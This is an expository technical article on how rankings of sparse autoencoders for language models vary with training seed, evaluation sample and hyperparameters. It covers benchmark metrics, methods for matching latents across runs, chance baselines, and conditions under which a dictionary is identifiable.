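# Seed, Sample and Hyperparameter Variability in Rankings of Sparse Dictionaries

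## Sparse dictionaries, their scores and where chance enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Single entries of this vector rarely have one meaning, since the same entry is often high in unrelated contexts. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, called its dictionary, and only a few of the weights are nonzero for any one token. Each learned unit, called a latent, consists of a rule for when to fire and a direction to add when it does. Many papers call latents "features", but that word is better kept for directions known or assumed to exist in the data, whether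 or not an SAE has found them.

Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and rank them by benchmark scores. But two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data, can get different scores, and so can a single SAE scored twice. A score gap between two designs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large these differences are.

### From activation vector to latents and back

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, with $m$ larger than $d$. When Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ was 2,304 and $m$ was 32,768. The encoder computes the latent activations $z$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input:

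$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j w_j .$$

Latent $j$ owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and one column $w_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the responses to zero. The average number of latents that stay active on one token is the SAE's L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the training loss in a form general enough for most designs:

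$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activations that are not sparse. The third is optional and revives dead latents, which have stopped firing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. None of the terms depends on what the latents mean. The first two terms conflict, because more active latents make reconstruction easier.

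The designs differ mainly in how they obtain sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative responses to zero and adds the sum of the remaining activations to the loss, which pushes the weak ones down to zero as well. The penalty also shrinks the activations that survive, and the experimenter reaches a desired L0 only by tuning $\lambda$.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and its L0 is simply $k$.
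- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use many latents and another very few. After training, a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest active values in a number of batches, takes over, so that the result for one token no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.
- A JumpReLU SAE passes an activation through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. A penalty on the number of active latents keeps the code sparse, and its coefficient needs tuning just as the L1 penalty does.
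- A Matryoshka SAE usually takes its sparsity from the BatchTopK rule but trains several nested dictionaries at once: in one of Chanin's configurations the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,192, then all 32,768. The loss adds up the errors of the nested dictionaries, so each prefix becomes usable by itself.

TopK designs let the experimenter fix L0 in advance, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reach a target L0 only approximately. Bussmann and colleagues point out that, for this reason, earlier evaluations of JumpReLU compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity. Part of a score gap between two architectures can therefore come from a difference in L0, even without any random variation.

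### What the scores measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defined the standard suite of eight metrics and released over 200 SAEs with it.

Reconstruction is the oldest yardstick. The plain version is the mean squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and explained variance is one minus that ratio. The SAEBench metric called loss recovered looks at the effect on the language model instead. It puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and compares the model's error at predicting the next token, $H^*$, with its error when untouched, $H_{\text{orig}}$, and when the whole vector is zero, $H_0$:

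$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

Zeroing the vector does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The other metrics exist because an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing. With unlimited latents, it could assign one to every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1.

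Sparse probing tests whether single latents line up with concepts that people have labelled, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography. For each concept, the metric picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on those $k$ alone, and reports accuracy on held-out text. SAEBench uses five datasets, split into 35 yes-or-no tasks. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets with one task each, so it has about three times as many tasks. It also chooses the strength of the classifier's penalty by cross-validation (trying several values on held-out parts of the training data).

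Feature absorption is a narrower diagnostic. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the SAE can use one fewer active latent by representing both concepts with the "pig" latent, so the "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs. The metric uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is known, and measures how much of a letter's signal is in latents other than the main ones for that letter. SAEBench reports one minus this amount, so higher is better.

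The autointerp score uses a language model to estimate whether a person could describe a latent in words. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that are not dead. For each one, GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. In a second call, the model gets the description and 14 shuffled passages, ten of them random, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

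The remaining four metrics change latents and watch what happens.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing one fact leaves related facts unchanged. It trains a mask that selects latents and then, for example, copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score measures whether it still gives French as the city's language. The disentangle score is the average of the two. Chanin swaps the names "isolation" and "disentangle" in an appendix, but the numbers there fit the definition above.

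Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with a set of classes, for instance several professions, and one classifier per class. It sets to zero the $N$ latents most relevant to class $i$ and records the fall in accuracy $D_{ij}$ of the classifier for each class $j$. The score is the average fall in the targeted classifiers minus the average fall in the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij} .$$

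Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that is biased on purpose. Its training data contain only, say, male professors and female nurses, so it can tell the professions apart by gender. The metric zeroes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} ,$$

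where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies before and after the zeroing and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. Both TPP and SCR depend on the choice of $N$, and practice varies even here: Karvonen and colleagues present their main results at $N = 20$, while Chanin treats 10 as the canonical value.

Unlearning measures whether an SAE can help delete a model's dangerous knowledge of biology. The evaluation picks latents that fire on biology papers and rarely on ordinary text, sets them to negative values whenever they fire, and tests the model on multiple-choice questions. It tries 16 combinations of settings and keeps the lowest biology accuracy among those that leave accuracy on unrelated subjects above 0.99. Chanin's audit leaves out unlearning because it requires chat models, and absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure.

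### Where chance and choice enter

A simple additive model keeps the sources of variation apart:

$$\text{score} = \text{architecture} + \text{settings} + \text{training seed} + \text{snapshot} + \text{evaluation}$$

Each term on the right is an effect, the amount by which its source moves the score. The architecture effect is the average score a design would reach over many training runs at reference settings, which is what a ranking is supposed to report. The settings effect covers deliberate choices in training the SAE and configuring the metric. The last three terms vary around zero. The training-seed effect belongs to one training run, the snapshot effect to the checkpoint saved and scored from that run, and the evaluation effect to one execution of the metric. The table assigns the individual sources to these terms, with examples from the SAEBench defaults unless noted otherwise.

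| Source | Chance or choice | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Chance | Training seed | Random numbers fill the encoder before training |
| Data order | Chance | Training seed | Training draws at random from a buffer of 250,000 activations |
| Training length | Choice | Settings | 500 million tokens; 300 million or 1.5 billion in Chanin's runs |
| Sparsity and width | Choice | Settings | Target L0 from 20 to 640; about 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
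| Checkpoint | Both | Snapshot | Scores wobble between neighbouring checkpoints of one run |
| Evaluation sample | Chance | Evaluation | 1,000 test examples per probing task |
| Sampled latents | Chance | Evaluation | Autointerp sees 1,000 latents, about 1.5% of the widest dictionaries |
| Probe training | Both | Evaluation; settings | Random batches; chosen penalty, batch size, $k$ and $N$ |
| Judging language model | Both | Evaluation; settings | Its answers can vary; someone also chose the model |

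Some of these effects are easy to estimate in advance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.75, tested on 1,000 examples, has a standard error of about 0.014 from the test sample alone. Averaging over 35 independent tasks reduces this to about 0.002, which is one reason to expect scores from a suite with more tasks to vary less. The effect of the initial weights is harder to estimate. The loss has many local optima (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*), and the random starting point helps determine which one training reaches.

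The word "seed" also means different things in different papers. Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights, and their SAEs saw the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets both the initial weights and the text samples for training and evaluation, so the spread across seeds mixes two terms of the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave all their SAEs identical data in identical order, so their gaps between architectures include differences in initial weights but not in data order.

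When the same metric is run twice on one SAE checkpoint, with the same settings but different evaluation seeds, the first four effects are equal in both scores and cancel in the difference, leaving only the evaluation effect. Rescoring therefore isolates evaluation noise, but it is a poor way to compare designs because each score still contains the other effects. Suppose two architectures are equally good, but a lucky start raises one run's score by 0.010 and an unlucky start lowers the other's by 0.005. Averaging a hundred rescorings of each SAE would give a very precise estimate of the 0.015 gap, even though the gap comes entirely from how the two runs happened to start.

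The same arithmetic gives the noise in a proper comparison. If the two architectures have equal settings and similar noise, and each gets $n$ independent training runs, one checkpoint per run and $r$ independent rescorings per checkpoint, the difference between their average scores has variance

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{snapshot}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}{n\,r}\right) .$$

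Raising $r$ shrinks only the last part, while more training runs shrink everything.

Evaluation noise is also easy to overlook. Karvonen and colleagues required all metrics to be deterministic, so a default run of SAEBench should return the same number every time. But a fixed seed only repeats one random draw, and the score still depends on that draw. Chanin had to change the evaluation seed and turn off activation caching to see how much the scores varied.

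The model is a simplification, since effects can depend on one another. Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs ahead on most metrics at an L0 between 40 and 200 but often not above that range, so the effect of architecture varies with L0. The noise may also differ between architectures. It is safest to treat the model as a description of one metric at one fixed combination of settings, and to estimate the size of the noise separately for each architecture.

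### The same latents or the same score

Whether two training runs learn the same latents is a separate question from whether they get the same score. Two artificial cases show how much the answers can differ.

Renumbering the latents of a trained SAE, with each encoder row moved together with its decoder direction, produces a copy that computes exactly the same function with the same latents. The copy's autointerp score could still differ under the same evaluation seed if the metric samples latents by number, because the seed would then select different latents.

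Chanin built the reverse case by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and leaving the encoder alone, so that every latent fires exactly when it did before but adds the wrong direction. Metrics that depend only on when latents fire barely changed. Sparse probing scored 0.857 for the shuffled SAE and 0.858 for the intact one, and the sae-probes and autointerp scores agreed to three decimals. The scores that depend on the decoder fell sharply, with RAVEL disentangle dropping from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if its encoder row and its decoder direction both match the same counterpart. By that test the two SAEs would share almost no latents, although comparing decoder directions alone would make their dictionaries appear identical.

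Real pairs of training runs fall in between. Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared only 42% of their latents. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the signal for reconstruction, so two runs may differ in many latents and still get similar scores.

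## Counting the latents that two training runs share

Renumbering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, so comparing two runs position by position could find no matches even if both had learned the same dictionary. To count shared latents, researchers must decide which latent of one run to compare with which latent of the other, and how similar a pair must be to count. They make both decisions in different ways, which partly explains why one paper can report that two runs share 42% of their latents while another reports a consistency of 0.80 for SAEs trained on the same language model.

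### Finding a counterpart for each latent

Most measures start from the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Take two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $m$ latents each and directions $a_i$ and $b_j$. The simplest procedure looks up the nearest neighbour of every latent of $A$ and averages the cosines:

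$$\text{nearest-neighbour cosine}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j) .$$

Papers also call this the mean maximum cosine similarity. It allows several latents of $A$ to have the same neighbour in $B$. One-to-one matching rules that out by giving each latent of $A$ its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the average over this pairing into a score, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient:

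$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert} ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With synthetic data, where the true features are known, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one, and the result is then the GT-MCC.

A small example shows how much the choice of procedure can matter. Suppose each dictionary has three latents with these cosines:

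| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The nearest neighbours have cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, which average 0.87. If a cosine of 0.7 is enough to count as shared, all three latents of $A$ are shared. But $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, and one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ would leave $a_2$ with $b_2$, at a cosine of 0.30, and the cosines would total 2.00. The algorithm therefore pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 2.25. The average is now 0.75, and only two of the three latents are shared. $a_1$ no longer counts as shared, even though its cosine with $b_1$ is the highest in the table.

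Nearest-neighbour cosine also depends on which run the matching starts from. Starting from $B$, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.75, which average 0.77, and two latents count as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages over both matching directions for this reason.

The two procedures differ less in real dictionaries than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matches most latents to their nearest neighbour, and that the fraction of shared latents barely changes whichever procedure is used. One-to-one matching takes much more computation, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that matching a single pair of dictionaries with 131,000 latents each took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

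PW-MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine, so Song and colleagues treat two directions that differ only in sign as equivalent. This makes sense for methods whose coefficients can be negative, but in most SAEs a latent can only add its direction, so two latents with opposite directions do opposite things. Paulo and Belrose use the signed cosine instead.

### Deciding which pairs are shared

Counting shared latents requires a similarity cutoff, usually a cosine of 0.7, which has some empirical support. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the matched pairs form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common, so a cutoff between them is less arbitrary than it would be on a smooth distribution.

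Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both match the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. They find these matches by running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders. The average cosine is 0.72 where the two matchings agree and 0.33 where they disagree. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree.

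*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if the underlying features are well enough separated, the encoder and decoder matchings both converge to the correct pairing as the amount of data grows. The proof describes an ideal case, but it suggests that when the two matchings give a latent different partners, the data have not determined that latent. The paper reports how often the matchings agree as a separate measure from the cutoff.

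The percentage of shared latents can also depend on which latents are included in the denominator. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes latents whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.1 or less, since many of these collapsed during training. Two papers that apply the same matching cutoff to the same SAEs could report different percentages if only one excludes such latents.

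All of these measures describe a pair of runs. The reappearance rate describes a single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one run as the anchor, train $N$ others with different seeds, and count the runs that contain a close match for latent $i$ of the anchor:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\big(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\} .$$

Here $b_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in run $k$, and the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule uses only nearest neighbours and decoder directions, so it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents of the anchor is the average fraction shared with another run. The estimate for a single latent is imprecise unless $N$ is large. For example, when $N$ is 8, the estimate for a latent that truly reappears half the time has a standard error of 0.18.

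One can also match latents by when they fire instead of by their weights. Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, did this for dictionaries trained on CLIP, a model that links images and text. They recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and matched latents with similar records. The methods they compared ranked the same as under decoder matching on all three consistency metrics they tried. They tested only one model with three seeds, and the scores may still have differed even though the ranking did not change.

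### Why 42% and 0.80 are hard to compare

The 42% figure comes from two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, which Paulo and Belrose trained for 8 billion tokens on the output of a feedforward layer in the middle of Pythia-160M. EleutherAI's earlier write-up describes the same setup and rule but gives 53%, so the percentage for one pair of runs is probably only approximate.

Many of the latents missing from a second run are also missing from further runs. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, matched all 36 pairs among the nine, and took each SAE in turn as the base. On average, about 35% of the base's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight (0.58 to the eighth power). Some latents therefore recur reliably, while others almost never do. As runs were added,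 the unmatched share fell, and Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits this decline better than one that falls to zero.

A latent found in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the latents and then test the descriptions. Latents that recur in more runs score higher on average, but many that appear in only one run also score well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its best match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about single characters.

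Their lowest headline figure is 30%, for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. (Width, sparsity and architecture all affect the overlap.)

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds per design. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, which is close to a best case because they tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC.

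A mean cosine and a fraction of latents above a cutoff are different quantities, so a mean of 0.80 does not imply that 80% of latents are shared, and the two papers do not necessarily contradict each other. If 70% of latents had perfect counterparts and the rest had cosines of 0.33, the mean would be 0.80 and the fraction 70%. If every latent had a cosine of 0.80, the mean would be the same but the fraction would be 100%. If every cosine were 0.69, the mean would fall only to 0.69, but the fraction would be zero.

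Both papers publish enough detail for a rough conversion, though neither reports the bounds below. Song and colleagues sorted 16,383 matched pairs by cosine and found 13,640 above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. Since the mean is 0.80, at least 48% must be. In the other direction, Paulo and Belrose report averages of 0.72 and 0.33, and their two matchings agree on at least 42% of latents. This puts the mean cosine between their two runs at 0.49 to 0.72.

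On a common scale, Song and colleagues' SAEs still look more consistent, but the gap is smaller than "42% against 0.80" suggests. Part of the remaining gap may come from the stricter rule, which also requires the encoders to match. The SAEs also differ in width, training length, layer and how each team chose the settings, so neither number describes TopK SAEs in general.

Song and colleagues also checked whether pairs of latents with a high cosine have similar meanings. For 20 pairs in each range of cosines, they had a language model describe both latents and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 1.71 in the lowest range, 4.12 between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.28 above 0.58. This supports cosine as a measure, but the top range is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

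### How much agreement chance produces

Two dictionaries of random directions also have a nearest-neighbour cosine above zero, since each latent can choose the best of many candidates. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of two random directions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ such cosines is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

For $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, the width of Pythia-160M, this gives 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. A finer calculation gives about 0.14. Chance is therefore a minor issue for Song and colleagues' 0.80. It matters even less for counts of shared latents, because a cosine of 0.7 between random directions in 768 dimensions would be 19 standard deviations from zero.

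The results differ in low dimensions, which many tests on synthetic data use. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents on it. The TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and the ReLU SAEs reached 0.63.

Random directions would score about 0.64, by a separate calculation that is not a result from the paper. In 8 dimensions, the absolute cosine $t$ of two random directions has a density proportional to $(1-t^2)^{5/2}$, and the largest of 16 independent draws averages 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers this average because two latents cannot share the same match. The 0.64 comes from treating the 256 cosines as independent, an approximation that could be off by a hundredth or two. The square-root formula would give 0.83, but it assumes many dimensions and so does not apply here.

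By this measure, the trained ReLU SAEs ended up no closer to the true features than random directions. They had done somewhat better earlier in training, with a peak score of 0.72. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1 gives TopK about 0.92 and ReLU about 0.

The same experiments served to validate PW-MCC as a stand-in for GT-MCC, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The two scores rose and fell together during training and ended close to each other. They diverged when the SAEs had more latents than there were true features. SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features had a GT-MCC of 0.95 but a PW-MCC of only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the features, but with the extra latents, different runs learned different versions of them. Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that either run has missed features, at least when the dictionary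 is larger than necessary.

Low dimensions can also make a matched cosine hard to interpret. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied SAEs to small networks trained to solve physical equations. It interprets a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as different seeds finding different but equally valid decompositions. That value would be well above chance in 768 dimensions, but in a layer 64 units wide, 256 random directions would also have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.35.

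*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a chance baseline, the expected score of random dictionaries, from extreme value statistics, and reports predictions within 0.03% of simulated scores for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, with 128-dimensional activations, the SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20. Agreement between seeds was still near chance then. It kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that a dictionary has converged.

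Liu also reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for Pythia-410M, but this does not mean that its dictionaries are more reproducible than those of the small transformer. The two numbers for the small transformer imply a chance level of about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance. The maximum ratio differs from layer to layer, while the maximum rescaled score is always 1. The small transformer's score of 0.73 rescales to about 0.61.

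*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* argues for a separate baseline for each metric, since nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching have different chance levels. It found that decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level when computing time was short, even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in what the latents do lagged behind.

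Random directions are only the most basic baseline, and real dictionaries can exceed it for uninteresting reasons. For example, if the activations mostly occupy 100 of the 768 dimensions, the directions in both dictionaries will also lie mostly in those 100, and the formula gives 0.44 instead of 0.16.

Starting runs from the same point can also make their latents match more closely. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary to combinations of data points and which earlier work had presented as unusually stable. These SAEs also usually start every run from the same cluster centres of the data. When Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary but no restriction, its mismatch between runs on Pythia-160M fell from 0.200 to 0.112. The full archetypal design had a higher mismatch, 0.170, so the stability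 came from the initialisation. Paulo and Belrose point to a similar problem with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. All of its SAEs started from the same random seed, which probably helped another group match latents across neighbouring layers.

Dead latents can produce a third kind of false agreement. In Liu's experiments, restarting them during training raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level of runs without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would therefore have given a misleadingly good result.

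Quality scores also need such baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of the SAEs at random values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### Why 36 pairs are fewer than 36 observations

Agreement is measured between pairs of runs, so $S$ runs give $S(S-1)/2$ scores, or 36 for nine runs. These 36 scores are not independent, because each run contributes to eight of them. If one run landed in an unusual solution, all eight of its scores would be low.

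A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let the score of runs $i$ and $j$ be

$$s_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij} ,$$

where $u_i$ is how typical run $i$ is and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If these terms are independent with variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average over all pairs has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{S(S-1)} .$$

The first term shrinks as the number of runs grows, and the second as the number of pairs grows. Dividing the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of pairs gets only the second term right. In the worst case, where all the variation comes from the runs, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{S-1}$, or 2.8 for nine runs. A safer method is to leave out one run at a time, with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes.

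Song and colleagues write that, in their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC. That may be enough to distinguish designs as far apart as their best and worst. But two runs give only one score, with no information about its spread, and three runs give three scores that aren't independent, because any two of them share a run. The thousands of latents in each dictionary make the score for one pair precise, but they don't show how it would change with new seeds.

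### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can add the same direction and still fire on different inputs. A researcher who removes a latent to change a model's behaviour therefore can't use decoder cosine or PW-MCC to determine whether removing its counterpart from another run would have the same effect.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For a latent in one SAE, Li subtracts its contribution at one layer, runs the rest of the model and records the change $\delta$ in the output. The same procedure with the latent's Hungarian partner from another run gives a change $\delta'$. The error compares the two over a set of images:

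$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched each latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

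| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, so the usual cutoff excluded none of them in these settings. But some close matches had different effects and failed, from 11% in the most favourable setting to 41% in the least favourable. As in Paulo and Belrose's data, the pairs that passed were concentrated in certain latents. In the three settings, 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents passed with their partners in all four other runs.

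The controls make it unlikely that pairs pass by chance. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs with a partner in these SAEs passed in any setting. In two of the settings, Li also trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li kept the real SAEs but exchanged the partners among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The test can also detect true matches, since every latent passed when paired with a renumbered and rescaled copy of itself.

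The shares depend on the chosen limit. In the third setting, 61% of pairs would pass at a limit of 0.1 and 75% at 0.5. The results may not apply to language models. Each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, and in DINOv2's layer 6 an average of 552 latents were active at once.

Li also compared the contributions of two latents at the layer where the SAE sits, before the rest of the model runs. The error there is

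$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how similarly the two latents activate across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. This formula helps to explain why 0.7 is too lenient. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, and it then equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$ it can never fall below 0.51, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same inputs. To get it down to 0.25, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.87. When Li fitted cutoffs to predict which pairs pass, the result was 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

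Those two cutoffs gave the wrong prediction for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while the error at the layer gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34. Li added this second rule after seeing the main results, but it remained more accurate on new images and on a second sample of latents. It is also much faster, adding 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, compared with about 1.1 seconds for running the later layers. It can still miss a difference that only develops in later layers. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, measured on images not used to select it.

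## Why different seeds find different latents

Two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries for two reasons. Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, so which one a run finds depends only on its starting point. Or one dictionary may fit best, but training stops at a worse one that depends on where it started. Longer or better training could help only in the second case.

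### A loss with many minima

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the non-convexity of the SAE loss. On a convex loss, the average of two minima is also a minimum, so all runs converge to the same connected set of minima. The SAE loss isn't convex, because a trained SAE and a copy with its latents renumbered have the same loss, but averaging their weights would blend each latent with an unrelated one and give a much worse SAE.

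Minima that differ only in how their latents are numbered are harmless, but others contain different directions. A non-convex loss can have such minima, but non-convexity doesn't imply that they are common. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected different minima to share more latents than they found. A fuller explanation has to specify when more than one dictionary is compatible with the data.

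### When only one dictionary fits

The theory of dictionary learning gives conditions under which sparse data determine the dictionary completely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on PW-MCC, apply one such result to SAEs. It rests on the spark condition. A dictionary $W$ meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if

$$W z = W z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } z, z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

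In other words, no activation vector has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents. This holds exactly when any $2k$ directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If $2k$ directions were dependent, some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, would equal zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side would give two codes for the same vector. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ independent directions, so $2k$ can't exceed $d$. With $k = 20$, $2k$ is 40, well below the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M.

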